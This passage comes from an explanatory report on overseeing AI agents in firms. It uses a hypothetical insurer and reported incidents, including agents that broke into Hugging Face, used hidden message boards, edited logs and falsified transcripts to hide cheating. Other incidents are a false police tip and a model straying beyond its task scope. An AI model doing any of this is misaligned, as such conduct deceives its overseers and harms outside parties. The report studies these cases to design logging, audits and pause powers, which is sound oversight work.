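| Permissions | What each agent is able to do, whatever its owner intends |
| Instructions, with earlier versions | What staff told the agents to do, and when they changed it |
| Action logs | What the agents did, and at what time |
| Transcripts | What an agent had read and written before it acted |
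| Incident tickets | Which faults staff had already noticed |
| Vendor contracts | What data the vendor keeps, and whether it must announce changes to the model |
| Staff who run the agents | Shortcuts, reasons and worries that nobody wrote down |

The water-damage refusals show why the office needs more than one of these sources. Suppose the action log records that the agents refused 900 water-damage claims in a quarter. From the log alone, the office might conclude that customers had sent poor evidence. The transcripts show that the agents treated a blurred photograph as if the customer had sent none. Earlier versions of the instructions show that in March someone replaced "ask for another photograph" with "decide on the evidence supplied". Claims handlers complained about the results in two incident tickets, and a colleague closed both as duplicates. The change of wording would look like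 an accident if an engineer had not explained in an interview that the director wanted fewer open claims by the end of the quarter.

The office should get each agent's permissions from the systems themselves, because an owner's description may be wrong, as Crane's would have been for the token at PocketOS. The inventory also needs an independent check, since a team that set up an agent without approval won't have listed it. The office could compare the inventory with the vendor's bills and with the accounts that log in to the claims system.

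Access to people means private interviews, without the claims director attending or receiving a summary afterwards. A firm can require its current employees to answer, but it has little power over people who have left. Most US inspectors general have a similar problem, because they can demand documents from outsiders but can't compel a former employee to testify. An overseer who learns that a key engineer has resigned should hold the interview before the engineer's last day.

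### Logs that nobody under review can change

These records are useful only if neither the agents nor their managers can alter them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' transcripts and found that the agents commonly edited log files they could reach, hoping to hide cheating from the program they expected to score them. The transcripts were unaffected because a separate mechanism had recorded them.

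Even with separate recording, agents falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. Every case the investigators found was a small test and easy to spot. They looked for subtler forgeries and found none, but point out that a good enough forgery might leave no trace in a transcript.

Rein (2026) concludes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that firms should treat whatever an agent writes as untrusted, and protect the systems that record and display it as carefully as any other critical security system. Rein, who works at METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, thinks current agents are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, so most firms probably have some time to make these changes. The recording systems also need testing. According to METR's *Updates*, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety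 organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and in October 2026 they reported several new weaknesses.

Managers can lose evidence without forging anything. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe a hypothetical but very plausible audit finding in which a company's routine deletion schedule had wiped key conversation data before investigators asked for it. They suggest keeping flagged sessions for longer, perhaps 90 days. Even that could be too short for the insurer if customers typically take four months to dispute a refusal, because the transcript would already be gone. The claims director could cause this by approving a cheaper storage plan, perhaps without thinking about the refusals.

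A sound arrangement starts with a logging system outside the agents' own environment. Agents can add entries but can't change or delete them. Each entry carries the time and a short code calculated from its own content and the previous entry's code. If someone alters an old entry, its code and all later codes no longer match. The oversight office saves a copy of the latest code every evening, so nobody can recalculate the whole chain undetected. The firm needs the office's consent to shorten the time it stores the logs.

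The codes show that nobody changed an entry later, but an entry that was false when written also has a valid code. The office therefore also needs records that the agents did not help make. If an agent logs that it asked a customer for a better photograph, the mail server should have a copy of the message.

Outside records can also reveal gaps in the log. The office could draw 100 payments at random from the bank statement and look for each one in the log. If 3% of all payments were missing from the log, the chance of finding all 100 would be about 5% (0.97^100). Finding all 100 would therefore be good evidence that fewer than 3% are missing. Wijk and colleagues similarly traced 100 of the agents' messages back to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them.

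The investigators also had to reconstruct the order of events, because their transcripts showed roughly when each agent started and finished but not when it took each action. Recording the time of every action as it happens takes very little effort.

### Assurance against security

More access allows better checking, but each additional reader might leak a secret. Gomez and colleagues weigh this benefit against the risk for companies that build AI, sorting information into four kinds taken from earlier work.

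Structural information, such as organisation charts, policies and board minutes, is the least sensitive kind, and Gomez and colleagues see the clearest case for unrestricted access to it. An auditor can use the minutes to check whether a system went live despite a recorded safety concern that was still unresolved.

Procedural information covers the written procedures and system documents that set out how a company carries out its policies. An attacker could use it to get around a safeguard. But auditors who can't see it can assess only the company's stated intentions, not whether its controls are well designed.

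Auditors need operational information, such as interviews, walkthroughs and incident records, to find out whether people follow the procedures. Gomez and colleagues mention audits of Boeing's 737 MAX that found staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures. This information is sensitive partly because it is embarrassing, and a company can easily cite security concerns when it wants to avoid embarrassment.

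Technical information includes logs, test results, system settings and a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Someone who stole the weights of a dangerous model could do enormous harm. Yet an auditor without technical access can't judge a model at all, and can say little about the systems around it. One test that Gomez and colleagues propose checks whether the version a company deployed is identical to the one that passed its safety tests, which requires access to both.

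Auditors give "reasonable assurance" when they have enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, and "limited assurance", a weaker statement, when they have less. Gomez and colleagues say that an auditor who can't get the necessary access should give only limited assurance and explain how the gaps affect the conclusion. This gives a company some reason to grant access, because its board may ask why the auditors could offer no more.

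Three methods let a company give auditors access without showing everything to everyone. Under tiered access, general auditors read policies and governance documents on ordinary company systems, and only technical specialists see model weights or the details of security incidents. Those specialists work in a clean room, a closed workspace with no outside network, clipboard or external drives, so they can examine material but can't copy it. The company logs everything they do there. It can also limit how long auditors have access and how much they can request. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, read the hidden reasoning of two OpenAI models for a set period, with a cap on how much it could request.

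Gomez and colleagues borrow these methods from banking supervision, merger reviews and classified work, but have no data on how the methods affect audits of AI companies. The methods could also weaken oversight. A time limit can end a review just as it starts to turn up something useful. The clean room's log shows which files the auditor opened, and a manager who learns that the office is looking at blurred photographs has time to prepare an explanation. At the insurer, the log of the overseers' searches should go to security staff outside the claims department, who should not pass it on.

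In-house overseers have an advantage here because they already work inside the company's security perimeter. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a company could let only its own auditors, or even only the chief audit executive, see the most sensitive material, and have outside specialists rely on what those people confirm.

### Privacy, legal privilege and vendors

The insurer's claims files contain medical reports and photographs of people's homes. Privacy laws such as the GDPR require a firm to use no more personal data than a task needs, and a manager may cite this rule to keep the office out. The objection may be sincere, and the FBI's lawyers were also relying on real secrecy laws, but it usually concerns how the office should see the files, not whether it should. The insurer can replace names with codes for the first reading and let the office look up the names when it needs to phone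 a customer. It should also tell customers in its privacy notice that internal reviewers may read their files, so that nobody first raises the issue during an investigation.

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. A customer who sues a firm can't normally demand those documents, and firms worry that sharing them widely will destroy the protection. That is a fair reason to keep a lawyer's memo about the refused claims away from outsiders, but a poor one for withholding the logs. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that privilege covers communications with lawyers and not the underlying facts, so a log doesn't become secret because a lawyer has asked for a copy. If the general counsel claims privilege over something the office wants, the committee's own lawyer can read it and decide which parts the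 office may see.

A vendor may also have good reasons to withhold data, since its systems hold other customers' information. But the insurer can't investigate properly without a right to see the relevant records. It has the most bargaining power before it signs, so the contract should let its overseers inspect those records, oblige the vendor to preserve them after an incident, and require notice before the model changes. In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to secure some of these rights since January 2025. Their contracts for technology that supports critical or important functions must include rights of access, inspection and audit, though the parties may agree on other forms of assurance where an inspection would affect the vendor's other clients.

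A small customer may get no more than a certificate from the vendor's own auditor, which covers only what the vendor chose to have audited. The customer can still record its own side of the exchange. The insurer can log everything its systems send to the model and everything that comes back, because it all crosses the insurer's network. The log won't show how the vendor trained the model, but it would have been enough to find the blurred photographs.

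### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in illustrates how access terms affect findings. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They took no fee from OpenAI but used computing credits from the company worth about $400,000 by their own estimate.

On 29 July 2026 they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question and set the period to be covered, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement left out whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards had worked, and how well OpenAI had investigated the incident. The inquiry also excluded OpenAI's reports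 that agents were using unauthorised message boards from May and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July.

The visit was planned to last two days. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and received some 200 more while on site. A full copy of the agents' main message board arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators said they could not draw confident conclusions. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August, and they worked out that their transcripts covered only a minority of what the agents had done. OpenAI repeated the analysis and estimated the share at about 30%.

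For a third visit in mid-August, OpenAI gave the investigators 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search that they could check. The investigators already had some of these, but with the new ones they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July. They learned only on this visit that agents had falsified some of the records. The inquiry was planned to last two days and would have missed this if it had ended then.

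Other limits remained to the end. The investigators could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model and closed it to its own researchers as well. The investigators could request data from OpenAI's systems but not search for it themselves. OpenAI said the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general account of the terms, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

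In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) accused OpenAI of taking steps to limit independent accountability and asked whether it had restricted what the investigators could see. Representative Casar's office complained in a letter that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not a public release. Other critics thought the team was far too small, and argued that a report should not count as independent when the company could edit it and its writers hoped to be invited to the next inquiry.

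The investigators concede part of this. They write that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders again, and that this influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Their unusually candid account describes the same gradual pressure that Moore and colleagues found in auditing, and an employee of the company would feel that pressure more strongly.

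The investigators worry at least as much about their method. They had far too much material to read, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports their warning that this could weaken the findings. The analysing agents produced well over a thousand pages, made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but are not confident that they would have noticed. An overseer who uses an AI model to read transcripts should probably choose one from a different developer than the model under review, and check a sample by hand.

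Even so, the outsiders learned a great deal. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, was disappointed by OpenAI's own account, which mostly confirmed what he already knew, but astonished by the outsiders' account. OpenAI also twice gave them more data after they showed that what they had was incomplete, which doesn't fit well with a cover-up. The narrow scope is the more serious objection, because more days on site would have improved the answers to the seven questions but could not have shown whether OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation were any good.

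### What METR had asked for

On 28 July, the day before it agreed to the terms, METR published its view of what such an inquiry needs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposals, which go well beyond what the investigators got.

| Access that METR proposed | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved, to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
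| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete for one week |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, because training was out of scope |
| Ideally, retraining without parts of the data to see what changes | Nothing, for the same reason |

METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. By that standard, the six days were a reasonable start, but they left open why the agents behaved as they did, which is the most important question for preventing a repeat.

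An internal office has more time than a visiting team and can return repeatedly. It can't search a vendor's training data, but it can copy METR's first item on a small scale. If the contract requires the vendor to keep old model versions available, the insurer's overseers can rerun the refused claims on the version that refused them, once with the blurred photographs and once with sharp ones, to see whether the decision changes.

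They can also state the terms of their reviews, as METR does. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states at the top that it relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and that the company could have vetoed publication or removed any part, though it removed nothing. The insurer's office could begin each report to the committee with a similar note listing the records it requested, the records it received, and the name of anyone who refused a request.

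## Authority to stop an agent, and how warnings travel

The insurer's overseers now know why the agents refuse valid water-damage claims. The agents make 900 refusals a quarter, about ten a day, and 15% of them are wrong, so one or two customers a day go without money the insurer owes them. How long this continues depends on what the overseers are allowed to do about it.

### Four powers

A firm can give its overseers four powers over an agent. The powers differ most in what happens if the deploying manager ignores the overseer.

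| Power | Use in the water-damage case | If the claims director does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Recommend that the agents ask for a better photograph | The refusals continue |
| Demand a written answer | Make the director accept or reject the advice by a fixed date, with reasons | The refusals continue, but the committee knows who let them |
| Pause | Stop the agents from refusing water-damage claims | Human handlers decide those claims |
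| Refuse a restart | Keep the pause until tests show that the fault has gone | Human handlers go on deciding them |

An overseer who can only advise or demand answers has to argue while the agents keep running. If the overseer can stop the agents first, the director has a reason to settle the argument quickly.

Inspectors general can only recommend action, though US law puts some pressure on agencies to respond. An agency has six months to decide what to do about the recommendations in an audit report, and a year to finish carrying out that decision. If it misses the one-year deadline, the inspector general lists the matter in each report to Congress until the agency acts.

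In the mid-2010s, US Senate staff counted more than 15,000 open recommendations from federal inspectors general, with possible savings of about $87 billion. That total is a poor measure of how often agencies ignore good advice, because it includes new recommendations and ones that agencies were still carrying out. Agencies are also free to reject GAO's recommendations, and in recent years GAO has usually found that they carried out between 70% and 77% of them within four years. That rate may be respectable for a government programme, but in four years the insurer's agents would wrongly refuse about 2,200 customers.

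The cost of pausing agents over a false alarm depends heavily on how much the overseers stop. A common worry is that they will halt the business. Stopping all 200 agents would send 8,000 claims a day to human handlers. At ten minutes a claim and $1 a minute, that would cost $80,000 a day, if the insurer could find 167 spare handlers. Stopping only the refusals of water-damage claims would send the handlers ten claims a day, at a cost of $100.

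Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the customer $3,000, so that the fault does about $4,500 of harm a day. (These prices are invented.) The narrow pause is then worthwhile if the chance that the fault is real is above about 2% (100/4,500). The full stop would not be worthwhile even if the fault were certain. The insurer should therefore build in a narrow pause for each type of claim and decision before it needs one.

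Actions as fast as the deletion at PocketOS need an automatic stop. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one for the company's own tests. If a model appears to be trying to escape the test environment, the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Approving an agent and auditing it later

Overseers who approve each agent before it starts work can catch faults when they are easiest to fix, but they also become part of a decision they later have to audit. If an overseer had approved the March change that told the agents to "decide on the evidence supplied", then by June, reporting the 45 wrongly refused customers would have meant reporting the overseer's own mistake. Moore and colleagues suggest that the same difficulty may have kept Enron's auditors quiet. Approval also gives the claims director the excuse that the oversight office signed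 off the deployment.

Pausing an agent ties the overseer to the deployment much less than approving it does, because a pause is temporary and responds to a particular piece of evidence. Refusing a restart is closer to approval, since someone eventually has to authorize the restart. The insurer can limit the overseer's role by asking it to check only whether the fault that caused the pause still occurs. The claims director then signs the decision to restart and remains responsible for everything else the agents do. A different overseer should carry out the next audit.

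Prior approval is easier to justify where a pause would come too late, for example before a company releases a model that could help people build weapons. In that case, the approver and the auditor should be different people with different bosses. Schuett's plan for AI developers separates the chief risk officer from the chief audit executive for a similar reason.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

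Authority to stop agents is of little use if warnings don't reach the people who have it. OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The table is based on the company's two accounts, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
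| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not learn how much this mattered |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced a security alert to a test whose agents were using a message board | They advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an internal service failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | They took the service offline and repaired it |
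| 7 July | The repairs were in place | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 11 to 13 July | OpenAI did not know that its agents were breaking into Hugging Face | The tests continued |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 to 20 July | A new alert led investigators to OpenAI's own agents | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

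People inside the company had noticed the message board twice before the outage. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response in early July did not know that the board existed or what the agents' communication meant. The company says this happened because agents can behave in new ways that don't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. That seems plausible. The team in May saw odd behaviour by a model, the on-call staff had a security alert, and the responders in July had a broken service, so each group could deal with its own problem and miss the larger one.

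The restart on 7 July may have been the most damaging decision. The responders had found and fixed real weaknesses, but nobody had changed the agents' tendency to look for new ones. Agents were back on the internet the next day. Anyone deciding on the restart needed to ask both whether the service worked again and why the agents had attacked it.

Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were, because a company that tests thousands of agents sees a lot of strange behaviour. Even so, OpenAI concedes in its public summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", though the technical report says only "could have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The advice of 27 June is the hardest to excuse, because the staff had by then connected the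 alert to a particular test, and stopping that test would have done little harm compared with what followed.

Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI itself, since the outside inquiry's terms did not cover the company's safeguards.

A firm needs a complete inventory of its agents to ensure that an order to stop covers all of them. After OpenAI decided to stop using the family of models behind the break-in, it took more than a week to find everything. By 23 July staff had reported that all work using those models had ended, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version that was still in use.

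### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI has since begun to write down who does what. Its plan sets severity levels and defines which behaviour staff must escalate at each level, whether an automatic monitor or an employee noticed it. It also specifies which teams must join a response, who may pause or end the activity, who decides whether to notify outsiders, and who may approve a restart. OpenAI's need to clarify these points suggests that staff had been unsure about them in July.

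OpenAI now pages staff at any hour about the most severe alerts, and the people paged may end the experiment. The most concrete change is that OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers the page.

The new rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody made the case for stopping it. Under the new rule, it would have stopped unless somebody could show that the alert was false. The on-call staff could hardly have shown that, because they had just confirmed what the agents were doing.

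But a time limit can't prevent staff from wrongly clearing an alert. Busy people may judge alerts hastily to meet the 30-minute limit, and some of the people OpenAI pages work in research teams that may want the experiment to finish. A firm that copies the rule should have someone else recheck a random sample of the cleared alerts. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it made that estimate after it knew what to look for, and the page would have helped only if the recipient had stopped the test.

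In August OpenAI said that it had paused part of the training of its newest models and that its largest planned training run was still on hold, with significant costs and delays. An overseer who can order pauses this expensive will face strong pressure not to.

### A late report and a shelved model

Sometimes a warning has to leave the firm. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted the form as if it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and had gone no further.

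The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident. Such a delay can have two parts, the time before anyone at the firm notices and the time between noticing and telling the victim. Checking what agents have done more often shortens the first. Shortening the second requires a deadline and a named person responsible for telling the victim. A firm should record when it noticed each incident and when it told the victim, so that it knows which part to fix.

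Anthropic published the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes it among several kinds of unintended action. The company judged that these actions had minimal impact and said it had notified every government agency involved. But it was luck that the tip was labeled as spam. A more convincing one might have taken up detectives' time or led them to an innocent person.

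Two months after the break-in, OpenAI acted on a negative finding about one of its own models. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, which could do more complex work with less human help, in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, attributes the decision to safety concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model fell short of the company's standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reports that one failing was that the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks.

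This is good evidence that safety tests can hold back an important product, but it is only one case. Outsiders can't count the findings that executives overruled in private, and OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny that autumn. The timing also helped, because a model stays unreleased until somebody agrees to launch it, whereas the test in June was already running and would continue unless somebody intervened.

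### The duty in European law

European law will require some firms to give their overseers authority. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system in its work) must assign human oversight of any system the Act classes as high-risk to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. A deployer that has reason to think such a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and promptly inform the provider and the authorities. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

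These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

The Act doesn't define "authority" for this purpose. A separate article requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. But the Act doesn't require that person to be independent, so a firm could give the job to the claims director's deputy, who would have good reasons not to stop the system. Article 26 may not apply to the insurer, because the high-risk list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but doesn't mention claims for water damage to homes. The four requirements are still a sensible minimum for a firm that isn't legally bound by them.

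### The insurer's escalation path

The insurer could treat an alert as urgent if an agent pays more than its limit, uses a credential that is not on its list or tries to change a log. It could also treat an error rate above 5% in a sample of refusals as urgent.

| Time limit | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| The same day | Anyone who notices something odd | Enters it in a shared log, even if it seems harmless |
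| 30 minutes after an urgent alert | Overseer on duty | Shows that the alert is false, or pauses the affected type of decision |
| 2 hours after a pause | Overseer on duty | Tells the claims director, the head of oversight and, if the model may be at fault, the vendor |
| 1 working day after a pause | Claims director | States in writing the likely cause, the number of customers affected and the proposed repair |
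| 3 working days after a pause | Head of oversight | Keeps, narrows or lifts the pause, with written reasons |
| 5 working days after a pause | Head of oversight | Sends the committee's chair any pause still in force and any question the director has not answered |
| 2 working days after confirming harm to an outsider | Claims director | Tells the person or organisation affected, with a copy to the head of oversight |

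The times are guesses that the insurer should adjust after a few real incidents. The 30-minute limit assumes somebody is on duty, which a small office can't manage all night. Outside working hours, an urgent alert could pause the affected decisions automatically until an overseer arrives.

To restart the agents, the claims director applies to the head of oversight. An overseer who did not impose the pause reruns the refused claims and searches the shared log for earlier entries about the same agents. With a search like this, the people at OpenAI who restarted the tests might have seen the observations from May and June. If the fault is gone, the head of oversight confirms only that, and the director signs off on the restart.

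The claims director can't overrule a pause, but somebody must be able to, because a pause can also hurt customers. After a flood, hundreds of households might wait weeks for a human handler while the agents that could have paid them are paused. The chief executive could therefore lift a pause for up to 48 hours, after which it would resume unless the chair of the non-executive committee agreed to end it. The chair could also end a pause at the claims director's request, after hearing from the head of oversight.

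Whoever lifts a pause would have to enter their name, their reasons, the evidence they had read and the time in a log that nobody can edit. The system would release the agents only after that entry, so nobody could get them released by phoning the overseer on duty. The overseer could add a reply, and the chair would receive both at once. Every quarter, the committee would review what happened to customers after executives lifted pauses. If the chief executive had overruled eight pauses out of ten, those results would help the committee judge whether the overseers were pausing too readily or the chief executive was ignoring them.

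## Staff, skill and tests of the office's work

The insurer's overseers may now read any log and pause any type of decision, but they can act only on faults they notice. The 200 agents take about 100,000 actions a day, roughly a dozen for each claim. If the office has five reviewers and each checks 400 actions a day, at 72 seconds per action, together they check 2,000, or 2% of the total.

### What a small sample catches

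If the reviewers choose actions at random, they have a 98% chance of missing any one faulty action. A fault that occurs ten times in a day therefore has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98^10) of appearing in the sample at least once, and one that occurs 100 times has an 87% chance. A single disastrous action, like the deletion at PocketOS, has a 2% chance of being sampled, and the review would come after the damage was done. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault that occurs ten times, the office would need to check 26% of all actions, which would take 65 reviewers.

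A recurring fault is more likely to appear in the sample the longer it continues, but the harm also grows. A fault that occurs ten times a day has a 64% chance of appearing in the sample within five days. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a fault in the agent of Lovable, a company whose customers use it to build apps. The agent wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 apps went live with the fault, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

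A reviewer can also see a fault without recognising that it is part of a pattern. The agents wrongly refuse about 135 water-damage claims a quarter, and a 2% sample would include about three of them among some 180,000 actions. Different reviewers would probably see them, and each refusal would look like an isolated mistake. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, similarly argues that in the break-in at Hugging Face, a reviewer could understand what happened within one task and still miss how a discovery there shaped what other agents did. Singh argues that adding reviewers doesn't solve this unless their findings feed into one judgement about the whole operation.

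The office can do much better by concentrating its checks where faults would do most harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5,000 of the day's actions are refusals, large payments or changes to bank details. The office uses 1,500 of its 2,000 checks to review 30% of these, and spreads the other 500 over the remaining 95,000 actions. The table shows the chance of catching a fault at least once in a day if reviewers recognise every fault they look at, and if they recognise only 40%.

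| Fault | Random sample, all recognised | Random sample, 40% recognised | Risk-based sample, all recognised | Risk-based sample, 40% recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurs 10 times, 8 of them in the risky group | 18% | 8% | 94% | 64% |
| Occurs 10 times, all outside the risky group | 18% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| Occurs 100 times, all outside the risky group | 87% | 55% | 41% | 19% |

Sampling by risk finds faults very well where the office expects them, but makes faults elsewhere harder to find. The office should therefore also check some work at random and use the results to revise which work it treats as high-risk. The reviewers' skill matters as much as their number, because five reviewers who each recognise 40% of the faults they see find only as many faults as two reviewers who recognise them all.

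### How well people review agents' work

Forty per cent is a realistic figure for the share of hidden defects that people fix in an agent's code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew at least basic Python used a coding agent on six small programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but had a hidden defect. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. When they missed one, they were still highly confident 79% of the time that their code met every requirement.

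An obvious failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task whose checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

People seem to do even worse when they approve a stream of routine requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. That could mean that most requests are harmless, so Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. In each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built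 Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem approval fatigue and defines it as no longer paying close attention to what one approves. Anthropic was arguing for its own automatic check, however, and people who guard live systems may do better than testers with no code of their own at stake.

A similar drift seems to happen over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents submitted to public software projects. Between the first tenth and the last tenth of their 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. The study did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code, so some of the extra approvals may have been justified. But the reviewers whose approval rose most also tended to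 cut back most on comments, which looks more like habit than well-founded trust. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time.

The requests are often poor too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so the user could hardly have made an informed choice.

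Sending reviewers more to check can therefore backfire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests a day and reads each carefully with one who gets 500 and approves the one that matters without a proper check. Safety peaks at some point before every request is sent for review. The insurer's 400 checks a day may well be past that point. The office would catch more faults with 200 checks a day if reviewers then recognised more than 80% of faults instead of 40%.

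Clearer displays may not help much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a screen that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. The test had only 12 participants and could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

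### The limits of a human in the loop

Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a person can step in usefully only if they know what the agent can and can't do, can see what it is doing, and have real control over it. They think firms are therefore wrong to treat a person's mere presence as a safeguard. A pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it, but builders tend to offer pause buttons and approval prompts, partly because these are easier to make than a usable account of the agent's work.

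Having the full record doesn't solve this, because it can take too long to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the two US cities, among those where presidents were born, that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and checking how they reached the answer would have meant reading 7,230 words. That takes half an hour at 240 words a minute, but the insurer's reviewers have 72 seconds.

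Checking only an agent's answer is quicker, but it misses faults in how the agent reached that answer. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, scientists asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The right method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent instead used one fly's data to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they read how the agent had reached its result. An insurer's agent might similarly be right to refuse a claim, but do so for a reason that would later lead it to refuse a valid one. Reviewers should therefore follow some claims from beginning to end, even though this means checking fewer of them.

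Passi and Singh warn that the person in the loop can become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures that others shaped. An oversight office could end up in the same position if the insurer made it answerable for 100,000 actions a day and gave it five reviewers. Passi and Singh say that firms using agents should give the people responsible for them time, training, expertise and authority. Their fieldwork comes from a laboratory that was testing agents, so it shows that a correct answer can hide a bad method but not how often this happens. They are also mainly concerned with ordinary users. An oversight office has more time than a user with other work to do, but far more to read.

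### Effective challenge and the people who can supply it

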